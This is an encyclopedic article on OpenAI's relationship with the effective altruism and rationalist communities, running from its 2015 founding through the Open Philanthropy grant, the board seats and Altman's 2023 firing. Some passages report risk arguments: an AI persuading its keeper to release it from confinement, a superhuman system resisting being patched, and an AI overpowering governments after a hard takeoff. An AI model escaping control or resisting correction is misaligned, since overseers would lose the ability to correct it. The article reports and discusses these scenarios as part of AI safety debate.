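# OpenAI's relationship with the effective altruism and rationalist communities

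## The two communities and the founding of OpenAI

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. It began as a nonprofit research laboratory, which Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and several other researchers and engineers announced on December 11, 2015. At the time, Altman ran Y Combinator, which invests in young start-ups, and Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX. They expected that someone would eventually build artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely a machine that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, and they thought it could go very badly. Effective altruists and rationalists had been giving that warning for years. OpenAI took ideas from both communities, and later staff, money and board members. People in these communities also criticized it early on. Within a week of the launch, one of the best-known rationalist writers attacked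 its strategy.

### Effective altruists and rationalists

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Beatrice Nolan and Emily Forlini, 2026) traces it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to the charities that do the most good per dollar.

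Effective altruists' concern with AI follows from how they choose causes. As the journalist Karen Hao explains in *Gods and Demons*, a chapter of her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, they multiply the probability of an outcome by how good or bad it would be to get its expected value. They then look for problems that are large, tractable and neglected. By this calculation, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people has an expected toll of eight million deaths, not counting the future generations who would never be born. Existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, therefore became one of the movement's three main causes, alongside global health and factory farming. The movement counted rogue AI among these risks, along with pandemics and nuclear war.

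The rationalist community formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky, a decision theorist who, according to TIME (2023), attended neither high school nor college. He founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and the forum LessWrong in 2009. His essays on probability and errors in human judgement are the forum's core texts. He also helped found the study of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their creators want. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, also became a central writer in the community.

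Many people belong to both communities, but an effective altruist can give a tenth of her salary to malaria charities and think AI risk is nonsense, and a LessWrong regular need not donate at all. Effective altruism (EA) has pledges, charities, grantmakers and career advisers, spread over several causes. The rationalists have a forum and a way of arguing, and for Yudkowsky AI came first. This difference later mattered for OpenAI because EA organisations could offer a laboratory grants and recruits, while Yudkowsky could offer mostly arguments.

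### The warnings, and the decision to build anyway

A book carried the warning to a wider public. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, and The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) summarised its thesis: true artificial intelligence might be a greater danger than any earlier technology, nuclear weapons included. EA institutions took the argument up. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* turned to Bostrom on the question of how people might lose control of advanced systems. GiveWell evaluates charities, and it was the parent of Open Philanthropy, the largest funder associated with EA, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna mainly finance. (Open Philanthropy now goes by the name Coefficient Giving.)

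Altman had also read Bostrom. In early 2015, months before OpenAI existed, he published two posts on his blog. In the first, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. He argued that a machine could wipe out humans without malice, much as people wash bacteria off their hands, because most goals are easier to achieve with resources that humans are using. He called it "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to believe that such a machine would be dangerous but was far off or would never exist.

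In the second post, Altman asked governments to regulate AI by monitoring the leading projects, requiring safeguards against accidents and funding safety research. He doubted that the safeguards would prevent much beyond honest mistakes, and pointed readers to Yudkowsky's "AI-in-a-box" thought experiments, in which a confined AI tries to persuade its keeper to release it. The people he thanked for reading drafts included Dario Amodei, whom he singled out, Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy, and Luke Muehlhauser, then the head of MIRI. So by early 2015 Altman was already sharing drafts with prominent people in both communities.

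Musk had come to a similar view by then. *Superintelligence FAQ*, an introduction for lay readers, records that he called superintelligence "our greatest existential threat" and gave $10 million for research on the danger.

The founders also decided to build AI themselves. On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that someone other than Google had better do it first. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* compiles this and other correspondence made public through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it. A month later, Altman proposed that he, Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and Moskovitz, EA's main donor, govern the project. This was nearly two years before Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI any money. By November the proposed board had shrunk to Altman, Musk and Sutskever,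 with two outsiders to be added later.

On February 3, 2023, Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got "many of us" interested in AGI, had helped DeepMind (the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014) find funding, and "was critical in the decision to start openai". Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023), an issue of a small technology newsletter, reproduces the wording.

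The compliment is partly a jab, since Yudkowsky wants AGI stopped. It is also a recollection from seven years later and gives no details. The older documents support the general claim, since the box experiments and Muehlhauser's help both trace back to Yudkowsky's circle, but they do not show that his role was "critical". In the emails first proposing the laboratory to Musk, Altman gives Google as the reason and never mentions Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky said in December 2022 that, as far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met, so any influence would have come through his writing and the people around him.

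### The quarrel over openness

At the launch, OpenAI promised to spread AI as widely as it could. Musk and Altman explained why in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Musk thought that many AIs were probably better than a few, and Altman said that anything the group developed would be available to everyone. Levy asked whether this could also empower a Dr. Evil. Altman replied that many AIs, used by many people, would keep the occasional bad actor in check, but that nothing could counter a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else. They were thinking of Google's AI. Two months later, Musk told Brockman that Google's DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

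Alexander replied in *Should AI Be Open?*, published on Slate Star Codex on December 17, 2015. He thought Musk and Altman were wrong to focus on who would use a superhuman AI, because he doubted anyone could control it well enough to use it. He wrote that it would be cause for tears of joy if even Dr. Evil had a usable level of control over the first superintelligence.

He proposed a different pair of characters. Dr. Good understands that a badly designed AI could escape control and will test for as long as it takes, while Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first. Because testing is slow, Dr. Amoral would win any fair race. The hope had always been that the ablest researchers would join Dr. Good and make up for the delay. But Dr. Good loses that advantage by posting the basic principles of AI online, because Dr. Amoral can download them and skip the testing. Everyone's pace is then set by the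 most careless person in the world.

For Alexander, whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on two facts about AI, one of which is how fast it improves. If machines improve gradually, many groups will have roughly equal systems, there will be time to adjust them, and it makes sense to ask who owns them. Bostrom and others feared a "hard takeoff", a jump from feeble to superhuman in weeks or months. Alexander found this plausible partly because something similar had happened in evolution. It took about twenty million years to get from horned cattle to hominids with spears, but only tens of thousands to get from spears to nuclear weapons. The limits on human brains, such as the width of the birth canal, do not apply to computers, so going from an animal's intelligence to a human's might take little more than extra hardware. In a hard takeoff, there would be hardly any time when everyone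 "has" an AI, so distributing them would protect nobody.

AI is also hard to control. Programs follow the code as written, which often differs from what the programmers meant. Google Maps sometimes sent drivers towards cliffs despite years of work by excellent engineers. Google can patch Maps, but a system more capable than its makers might resist being patched. The makers would then have to test it while it was still weak, and open release takes that period away.

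Alexander then looked for a benefit large enough to justify the risk and found none. He argued that Microsoft had once looked like a permanent monopolist, but competitors overtook it. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so he did not see why AI would be reserved for the rich. Governments break up companies that grow too strong. The one frightening case was an AI that could overpower a government before the government noticed, but that would require a hard takeoff, in which publishing the research would be the worst thing to do. He concluded that AI should no more be open source than nuclear weapons. He was polite about the founders, who had read Bostrom and might know something he did not, and hoped they had some process for deciding which results to hold back.

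In private, the founders were already less committed to openness than they sounded in interviews. On November 20, three weeks before OpenAI's launch, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the organization released any technology that might compromise humanity's safety.

On January 2, 2016, a correspondent whose name is redacted in the published emails sent Musk a link to Alexander's essay and asked for his counter-arguments. Musk forwarded it, and Sutskever answered within the hour. He fairly restated the essay's argument that if a hard takeoff comes, and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then open-sourcing everything helps someone unscrupulous with enough hardware. He did not dispute it. He wrote that it would make sense to "start being less open" as AI came closer, and that the "Open" in OpenAI's name meant that everyone should share the benefits,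 but "it's totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) published the exchange eight years later, in a post answering Musk's lawsuit, to show that he had never thought the mission required open-sourcing AGI. The post's main text ends the quotation just before a parenthesis in which Sutskever added that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly the medium term "for recruitment purposes".

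His answer brought OpenAI much closer to Alexander's position, but it depends on closing at the right time. A hard takeoff gives little warning, so it would be difficult to recognise when to stop sharing research. Dr. Amoral also needs only the basic principles, which a laboratory that starts open and closes later will already have published.

Not everyone who worried about AI sided with Alexander. Bill Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, expected the first human-level AI to need enormous computing power, and he feared large secret projects more than open code. This is a serious objection to the worry that a careless stranger could download the code and build such an AI. OpenAI's own experience supports it, since by early 2017 its leaders had concluded that AGI would take vast computing power and billions of dollars a year. Viktoriya Krakovna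 (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported disagreement within the AI safety community, where many people had good reason to fear concentrated power.

By March 2017 the disagreement had narrowed. Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI broadly, and listed Alexander's essay among its sources. It added that OpenAI's more recent statements allowed for keeping some breakthroughs secure, and that it no longer knew of any clear disagreement.

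OpenAI went further in its Charter, a short statement of principles from April 2018. It said it expected to publish less of its research as safety and security concerns grew. It also made the unusual promise that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The promise addresses the race Alexander had described, in which each team cuts its testing for fear of falling behind the others. A company that only wanted to win would have had no reason to make it. The similarity to Alexander's ideas does not show who drafted the promise.

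Despite this, Yudkowsky condemned the launch. In a Twitter thread about how much credit billionaires deserve, he wrote that it had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and had destroyed a nascent spirit of cooperation among people working on AI. He thought nothing else that those involved had done in their lives could matter by comparison. Eric Markowitz reports in *Will AI save us or destroy us?* that Yudkowsky realised on the day of the launch that humanity probably would not survive. In a longer remark on the collection site Quotewise, Yudkowsky objected, much as Alexander had, that the founders had treated the danger as one of secret elites getting hold of AI, when the trouble was that nobody knew how to build it safely.

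The essay *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, which also circulated among rationalists, argued that a credible rival close behind DeepMind made DeepMind more dangerous, and that the results OpenAI shared would help create more rivals. Other rationalists answered that a race was probably coming anyway, in which case a laboratory with safety researchers on staff might be an improvement. Neither side can test what would have happened without OpenAI, and Yudkowsky's surviving judgments date from years later, when he had come to think the cause was nearly lost.

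### Working inside the laboratory

The people who went to work at OpenAI had mostly accepted Altman's premise that somebody would build AGI. If that was true, it mattered who was involved in building it. Open Philanthropy made this case in 2017, on the page explaining its $30 million grant to OpenAI. It argued that only a few organisations, chiefly OpenAI and DeepMind, were both aiming at transformative AI and employing top researchers. A close relationship with one of them would create opportunities for technical safety work, lend that work legitimacy, open careers to people who wanted to do it, and help to shape policy if powerful AI arrived soon.

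80,000 Hours, a careers charity that grew out of EA, offered individuals the same reasoning. Its review *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) lists what an employee gains: stronger models, more computing power, better-informed colleagues and access to the people who write a company's safety rules. An employee can also object, blow the whistle or resign. The review appeared seven years after OpenAI's first hires, so it shows the argument in its mature form but is weaker evidence of what moved any particular recruit in 2016.

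The best-documented early arrivals are Dario Amodei, the reader Altman had singled out for thanks, and Paul Christiano. In 2017 both were researchers at OpenAI and technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. They were EA-linked in the sense that they had a documented working tie to an EA organisation, though this is not certain evidence of their beliefs or motives. Jan Leike, who later helped to lead OpenAI's main alignment project, had held a fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute before he went to DeepMind and then OpenAI. The institute was Bostrom's centre at Oxford and another Open Philanthropy grantee.

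Hao describes a "Safety clan" inside the company, many of whose members were early adherents of EA. She also describes a second wave of newcomers, who refilled the group's ranks after Amodei and others left to found Anthropic. In 2021 and 2022, funding for EA-backed AI safety research passed $100 million a year, more than double the average of the previous seven years, and people on EA and AI safety forums urged one another to join the laboratories that seemed most in need of watchdogs, including OpenAI.

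Christiano, Amodei and Leike worked together on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that became central to the whole industry. People look at pairs of outputs from an AI system and pick the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict what people will prefer. Developers then train the first system to produce outputs that the second model scores highly, which moves the system towards behaviour people approve of. The method appealed to safety researchers because it offered a way to give a machine goals that its makers cannot spell out.

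It is also a way to make a chatbot people will pay for. Hao counts it among several methods that began as safety projects at OpenAI and later brought commercial success. The others are code generation and scaling laws, which let researchers predict how much a model will improve with more data and computing power. She reports that many safety-minded people came to feel that Altman had taken their work and used it against its purpose.

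Some of that anger may have been fair, but alignment research could speed up AI development without anyone misusing it. 80,000 Hours concedes that progress in alignment tends to speed up adoption and investment, because systems are more useful when they do what people want. It grants that human feedback training has arguably accelerated the field and left less time to deal with the risks. It still guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance, though it says that which research does so is very controversial. It also notes that faster progress now could prevent a more abrupt jump later, when computing power will be more plentiful. Its advisers reject the common excuse that somebody else would have done the job anyway. They argue that a company hires the person it expects to do the work best, and that if the work is harmful, doing it better makes things worse. Others hold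 that nobody should do anything to speed up AI until there is a plan for making it safe.

In the original 2023 version of its advice, 80,000 Hours listed the chance to shape a laboratory's approach, a hope that had drawn many people to the laboratories, among the main advantages of working at one. In the August 2024 revision, a few months after several safety-focused employees had resigned from OpenAI, it no longer listed this advantage and told readers that wanting to influence a company's culture or decisions "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there.

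## The Open Philanthropy grant and the board seats, 2017–2023

Effective altruists also gained a say in how OpenAI was run. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, and Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. The grant became the main financial tie between OpenAI and an EA organisation, and people who later accused effective altruists of buying influence over the company usually cited it.

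### The terms of the grant

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy proposed broader support of $10 million a year for three years, with Karnofsky and one other director jointly overseeing OpenAI's safety and governance work. The money was for general support, which lets the recipient decide how to spend it, and Open Philanthropy published no condition tying it to safety. Its influence would have to come through Karnofsky, who planned to visit about once a week and expected to argue for alignment research, careful study of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

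Open Philanthropy thought general support would probably do some good by itself, but wrote that the case for the grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It thought that if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would fairly likely have far more influence over events than organisations that studied the risks without building AI. It also doubted that anyone could plan usefully more than ten years ahead, so it preferred a close relationship with a leading laboratory to a bet on any one line of research. It said it was willing to invest a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large impact.

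Open Philanthropy called OpenAI's leaders "highly value-aligned with us". Their early disagreement about openness had faded, but Open Philanthropy said it would not be surprised by new disagreements, since the two organisations probably started from different assumptions and biases. It saw this difference as a reason to work together because it expected productive discussions.

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review each year and a deeper one after three years, before any renewal. It would ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did, whether OpenAI was still a leading laboratory, and how far OpenAI's leaders agreed with Open Philanthropy about AI risk. Renewal would depend on whether OpenAI was a significant force for reducing that risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one. Open Philanthropy does not appear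 to have published any of these reviews, though it may have carried them out privately.

Open Philanthropy disclosed its unusually close personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, OpenAI researchers who also advised Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy also wrote that it considered OpenAI and DeepMind the two organisations that best fitted its criteria, and that this view rested "in large part" on what its technical advisers thought. It did not say which advisers it meant, or whether Amodei and Christiano had recused themselves. It had consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations too, so the judgment did not come only from Amodei and Christiano, but a reader in 2017 could not tell how much of it did.

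### What each side got

The grant was very large for its field. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what it gave OpenAI. The grant was also large for OpenAI. Elon Musk donated $38 million to the laboratory in its early years, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), so Open Philanthropy's grant came fairly close to his total.

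Benjamin Ross Hoffman, a rationalist blogger, argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that OpenAI must be getting something other than money for the board seat, and that the obvious candidate was Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Some people had called the seat a bargain, since $30 million was only 3% of the billion dollars they expected OpenAI to have, but Hoffman found the low price suspicious because the money was too little to matter to OpenAI. He called the exchange "mutual validation". He was thinking less of people who already knew the field than of a newcomer who, a year later, wanted to know where to put resources for AI safety. The newcomer would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and read it as a recommendation. Because Open Philanthropy also funded the other safety groups, which had not spoken out clearly against OpenAI, the newcomer might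 take the recommendation for a consensus.

In the comments, one reader, who disclosed a friendship with the person who most strongly linked the two organisations, asked what evidence there was that OpenAI needed anyone's endorsement, given its famous founders and its success in hiring. Another pointed out that donors had pledged the billion dollars but had not necessarily paid it, so $30 million could be a large share of the cash available. Musk's $38 million makes that look like a good point. Hoffman replied that it left him with a different objection. He thought OpenAI's mission increased the risk from AI, and that a grant big enough to help it grow was a poor way to promote safety.

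In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, Open Philanthropy recalled that it had limited MIRI's 2016 grant to $500,000 partly because a larger one might have signalled a stronger endorsement than was warranted. It also had strong reservations about MIRI's research, and remained sceptical in 2017 even after an outside expert praised some of it. When it explained its grant to OpenAI, which was sixty times as large, it raised no similar worry about endorsement.

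The contrast hurt rationalists and effective altruists. The commenter who had disclosed the friendship said they had suffered a great deal socially for worrying about AI early, and now saw the resources going to more respectable people who had dismissed the problem three years before. She added that this had almost nothing to do with whether the newcomers would do the job better.

Dustin Moskovitz, who funded the grant, later defended it on the Effective Altruism Forum against the charge that it had sped up AI. He put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without it at "effectively 0%", which is hard to dispute, since OpenAI was more than a year old when it received the grant. He had reviewed communications from the time and talked to Karnofsky. Without the grant, he thought, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and set up its for-profit company sooner than 2019, or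 its original donors might have given more. He remembered Altman's offer of a board seat as closer to an invitation to join in, with "no worries if not", than an attempt to close a deal.

That is a reasonable answer to people who think the grant created OpenAI. It does not settle whether three years of extra money let the laboratory run more experiments, and so get an impressive result sooner or negotiate with investors from a stronger position. Progress in frontier research depends partly on how many experiments a laboratory can afford. Moskovitz hoped that taking part had slowed things down, and was "quite skeptical" that it had added to the acceleration, but he was judging his own grant, and we can't know what would have happened without it.

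His account also strengthens Hoffman's argument. If Altman could do without the $30 million and wanted Open Philanthropy to join anyway, OpenAI valued something other than the money. That may have been Karnofsky's advice, goodwill among the safety researchers it hoped to hire, or the endorsement Hoffman described.

In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky accepted that faster progress in AI leaves less time to prepare, and that this is bad, but said it was not the only consideration. He thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He said it was highly debatable whether OpenAI had been a negative force. He considered the grant separately, because much of its purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and he did not regard it as one of Open Philanthropy's worse grants.

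### Karnofsky's years on the board

For a while Karnofsky's position was stronger than the size of the grant would suggest. In February 2018 Musk left the board, officially to avoid a conflict with Tesla's growing work on AI. OpenAI (2018) then listed four directors: Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Karnofsky, the only one who had not helped found the laboratory. In the same announcement OpenAI welcomed Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent funder of work on existential risk, as a donor, and Julia Galef, a well-known rationalist writer and podcaster, as an adviser.

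Two months later OpenAI published its Charter, in which it promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that was close to AGI. No public document connects Karnofsky with the wording, though he was one of very few directors and the promise is the sort of thing Open Philanthropy had hoped to encourage.

There is little direct evidence of Karnofsky's influence. Moskovitz said that Karnofsky "was holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them, but gave no example of a decision this changed. He was unsure what he could share for legal reasons, and fairly noted that it is hard to establish what any one director changes. Still, Open Philanthropy had justified what was then its largest AI grant by the influence it expected to have, and six years later Moskovitz, its main donor, could describe that influence only in general terms.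 Some effective altruists pointed to OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then on alignment, but Karnofsky had left the board almost two years earlier.

The seat became more powerful during his term. When Open Philanthropy obtained it, OpenAI was a research charity. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit company to raise money from investors, chiefly Microsoft, and the nonprofit board then governed a business with commercial partners.

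### Anthropic

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and, with several colleagues, founded Anthropic, a rival laboratory that presented itself as more focused on safety. Their departures followed disagreements about OpenAI's direction and how seriously its leaders took safety. This was the first large break between OpenAI and people with EA ties. Open Philanthropy's 2017 disclosure had named two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Christiano, and Christiano also left around this time to start his own research organisation.

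Scott Alexander, in a passage that Scene Wiki's *Dustin Moskowitz* reproduces, wrote that Anthropic's founders included several effective altruists, though he could not tell whether Dario Amodei was one. He said its original investors included Moskovitz, Tallinn, various EA organisations and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Moskovitz and Tallinn had both put money into OpenAI a few years earlier. Open Philanthropy had argued in 2017 for close involvement with one of the very few leading laboratories, and the same reasoning could also support backing a new laboratory whose founders Open Philanthropy's leaders knew far better.

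Karnofsky now sat on OpenAI's board while his wife helped run a competitor. He stepped down in 2021, citing the potential conflict of interest. OpenAI did not announce his departure. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum inferred it that autumn from the company's website, which no longer listed him and now listed Helen Toner.

### Toner, McCauley and the question of whose seat it was

Toner joined the board on September 8, 2021. She was director of strategy at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University research centre she had helped establish. She had links to EA through Open Philanthropy, where she had worked under Karnofsky and which had given CSET $55 million. According to Kanebridge News' *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, she had started to distance herself from the movement in recent years. She said both she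 and the community had changed a good deal since 2014.

At the time, Altman and Brockman publicly presented her background as a reason to appoint her. OpenAI (2021) mentioned her work at Open Philanthropy when it announced her appointment, and Altman praised her "emphasis on safety, which is critical for our efforts and mission". Brockman said he valued her thinking about the long-term risks of AI.

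Many people have described Toner's seat as Open Philanthropy's. In the forum thread *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI?*, one participant guessed in 2021 that Open Philanthropy had bought a seat and that Karnofsky might have agreed to Toner as his replacement. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, written the day after Altman's dismissal in November 2023, Loeber called the seat "bought-and-paid-for" and inferred that Karnofsky had picked her.

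Karnofsky probably did suggest Toner, but Open Philanthropy did not own the seat. The grant ran for three years, so it had expired more than a year before she joined, and Karnofsky spoke of a board seat "for a few years". Open Philanthropy never claimed a right to name his successor. A commenter on Loeber's essay also pointed out that Karnofsky could nominate Toner but could not force her onto the board, and that she could not pass the seat on to anyone. Toner owed her appointment partly to a connection that began with the grant, but once appointed, she answered to OpenAI's nonprofit and its mission, like every other director.

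Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined the board earlier and with less publicity. Loeber, who pieced together the board's history from tax filings and archived web pages, could find no source for when or how she joined. According to her later deposition in Musk's lawsuit, it was in November 2018. Piedmont Exedra reported her testimony that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about a nonprofit she saw as built around its mission and "structured to resist pressure from investors". It is still unclear who proposed her. There is no public evidence that it was Karnofsky, who was on the board at the time, though some effective altruists have assumed so.

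McCauley's EA links were to organisations rather than to the grant. She sat on the board of Effective Ventures, the British charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours. She and Toner were also two of the six advisory board members of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group funded mostly by Open Philanthropy. Another of the six worked for Open Philanthropy. Loeber thought this made the two women's votes predictable and said he would have asked McCauley to give up her seat to a truly independent director. A commenter objected to his description of the centre as "highly ideological". The overlap shows that the two women moved in the same small circle, but not that anyone told them how to vote.

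### From nine directors to six

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever served on the board throughout these years. The table lists the other directors who joined from 2017 on. It is based mostly on Loeber's timeline, but McCauley's and Zilis's starting dates come from trial testimony.

| Director | Background | Joined | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Open Philanthropy | March 2017 | Autumn 2021 |
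| Reid Hoffman | LinkedIn co-founder, investor | March 2018 | January 2023 |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | April 2018 | Still serving in November 2023 |
| Sue Yoon | Technology and robotics | September 2018 | November 2019 |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | November 2018 | Still serving in November 2023 |
| Shivon Zilis | Technology executive close to Musk | 2020 | March 2023 |
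| Will Hurd | Former congressman and CIA officer | May 2021 | July 2023 |
| Helen Toner | CSET, formerly Open Philanthropy | September 2021 | Still serving in November 2023 |

Most of these people had no documented tie to effective altruism. OpenAI said it appointed Hurd because its goal required expertise in public policy. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, Zilis, who later had children with Musk, testified that Altman had invited her. She had asked Musk whether she should stay close to the company's founders, and had sometimes passed him information about the company after he left the board.

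At the end of 2021 the board had nine members, two of whom, Toner and McCauley, had EA links. Three others left in the first seven months of 2023. Reid Hoffman cited possible conflicts with his investments, though a commenter on Loeber's essay, citing Semafor, wrote that Altman had forced him out. Zilis gave no public reason, and Hurd left to run for president. OpenAI replaced none of them, and the same commenter cited newspaper reports that the remaining directors could not agree on candidates.

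The departures raised the EA-linked share of the board from two in nine to two in six, although nobody with EA ties had joined since 2021. The departures also reduced the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four. Toner and McCauley now needed two other directors to remove Altman, instead of three, and in November 2023 Sutskever and D'Angelo voted with them.

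## The November 2023 firing and the effective altruism explanation

Those four votes removed Altman on Friday, November 17, 2023. By Monday, prominent investors and journalists were attributing the firing to effective altruism, and that explanation persisted. But the directors said they fired Altman because they could no longer trust what he told them. They gave this reason at first in a single sentence and later in interviews and sworn testimony.

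### Five days in November

OpenAI (2023) announced that the board had concluded after a review that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", and that this hindered the board's work. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. It also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he quit. Microsoft, which had invested more than $10 billion, learned of the decision minutes before Altman did.

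The directors did not say what Altman had been less than candid about. The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* recounts the speculation and gossip that followed.

Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday night, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming service Twitch. On Monday Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman would join Microsoft with a group of colleagues. Nearly all of OpenAI's 700 employees were willing to leave too, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI's New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman*. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, expressed regret and signed the staff letter demanding that the board resign.

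Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal. In *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, told staff that the new directors were Taylor, the economist Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever and the two EA-linked directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. D'Angelo, who had voted with them to dismiss Altman, stayed.

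Toner later gave her view of the revolt in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said employees heard that either Altman would return at once, with a board of his choosing, or the company would be destroyed. Some were about to make a lot of money from a planned share sale, and others liked their teams and work. She also said that people who had had bad experiences with Altman were afraid to speak against him in case he came back.

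### The case for blaming effective altruism

The EA label was already awkward for OpenAI before the firing because a jury had just found Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous adherent, guilty of fraud. When the technology site VentureBeat asked about the board's ties to the movement, OpenAI answered, "None of our board members are effective altruists." Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’* mocked the denial, pointing to a 2020 post by Toner on an EA website and McCauley's seat on the board of Effective Ventures. Given those links, the denial was defensible only as a statement about how the directors described themselves.

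Days later, Altman's supporters argued nearly the opposite. Vinod Khosla, whose firm had invested in OpenAI, wrote in The Information that the directors' misapplication of their "religion" of effective altruism could have delayed free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that if the firing was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is a jibe at people who want AI to slow down.) Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, quoted Armstrong but conceded that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed.

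This explanation drew on several facts as well as investors' anger. Sutskever was helping to lead OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligent AI, and The Atlantic reported that he had commissioned a wooden effigy of an "unaligned" AI and set it on fire. Shear had said in September that he would cut the pace of AI development from a ten to a two. An OpenAI executive told staff that the firing was not a response to malfeasance, which made the board's complaint about candour look like a pretext. The Daily Beast opinion piece *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* combined these facts and concluded that the directors had exiled Altman as a heretic for moving too fast.

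Toner had also said during the crisis that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. Staff cited this in their letter as one reason the board should resign. Her reading of the mission was defensible, since the nonprofit existed to make AI benefit humanity and had no duty to keep a particular company alive. But to employees with jobs and shares at stake, it sounded like what Khosla was describing.

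The explanation also drew on a paper that Toner had co-written for her research centre, CSET, in October 2023. The paper was about "costly signals", statements or actions that will leave a government or company worse off if it does not follow through. In a case study on large language models, Toner and her co-authors wrote that OpenAI had published a detailed account of GPT-4's risks, but that the earlier release of ChatGPT had overshadowed it as a sign of the company's commitment to safety. They contrasted this with Anthropic, which had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. In their view, the delay showed that Anthropic wanted to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to have set off.

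The paper came out while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, and Altman told Toner that she had harmed the company. The paper, co-written by one of OpenAI's own directors, compared the company unfavourably with a rival founded by former OpenAI employees with EA ties. The Wall Street Journal reported that fears about effective altruism had troubled the board and the company for months, and that some of them centred on Toner. It also reported that executives had discussed reducing the company's EA associations to keep the press from portraying OpenAI as "a bunch of effective altruists". Sutskever was in the Slack channel where they discussed it.

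This reporting shows that the EA label mattered inside OpenAI, mainly to people who wanted the company to have less association with EA. It is better evidence of why some executives wanted Toner off the board than of why she and three other directors wanted Altman out.

### How the firing became a contest between two movements

Much of the press treated the firing as part of a larger conflict. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023), an article in The Economist, described a Silicon Valley divided between "doomers", many of them influenced by effective altruism, who feared that AI could cause human extinction and wanted regulation, and "boomers", who followed effective accelerationism. Followers of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a name that mocks EA, believe AI should advance as fast as possible. The article named the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as their leading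 voice.

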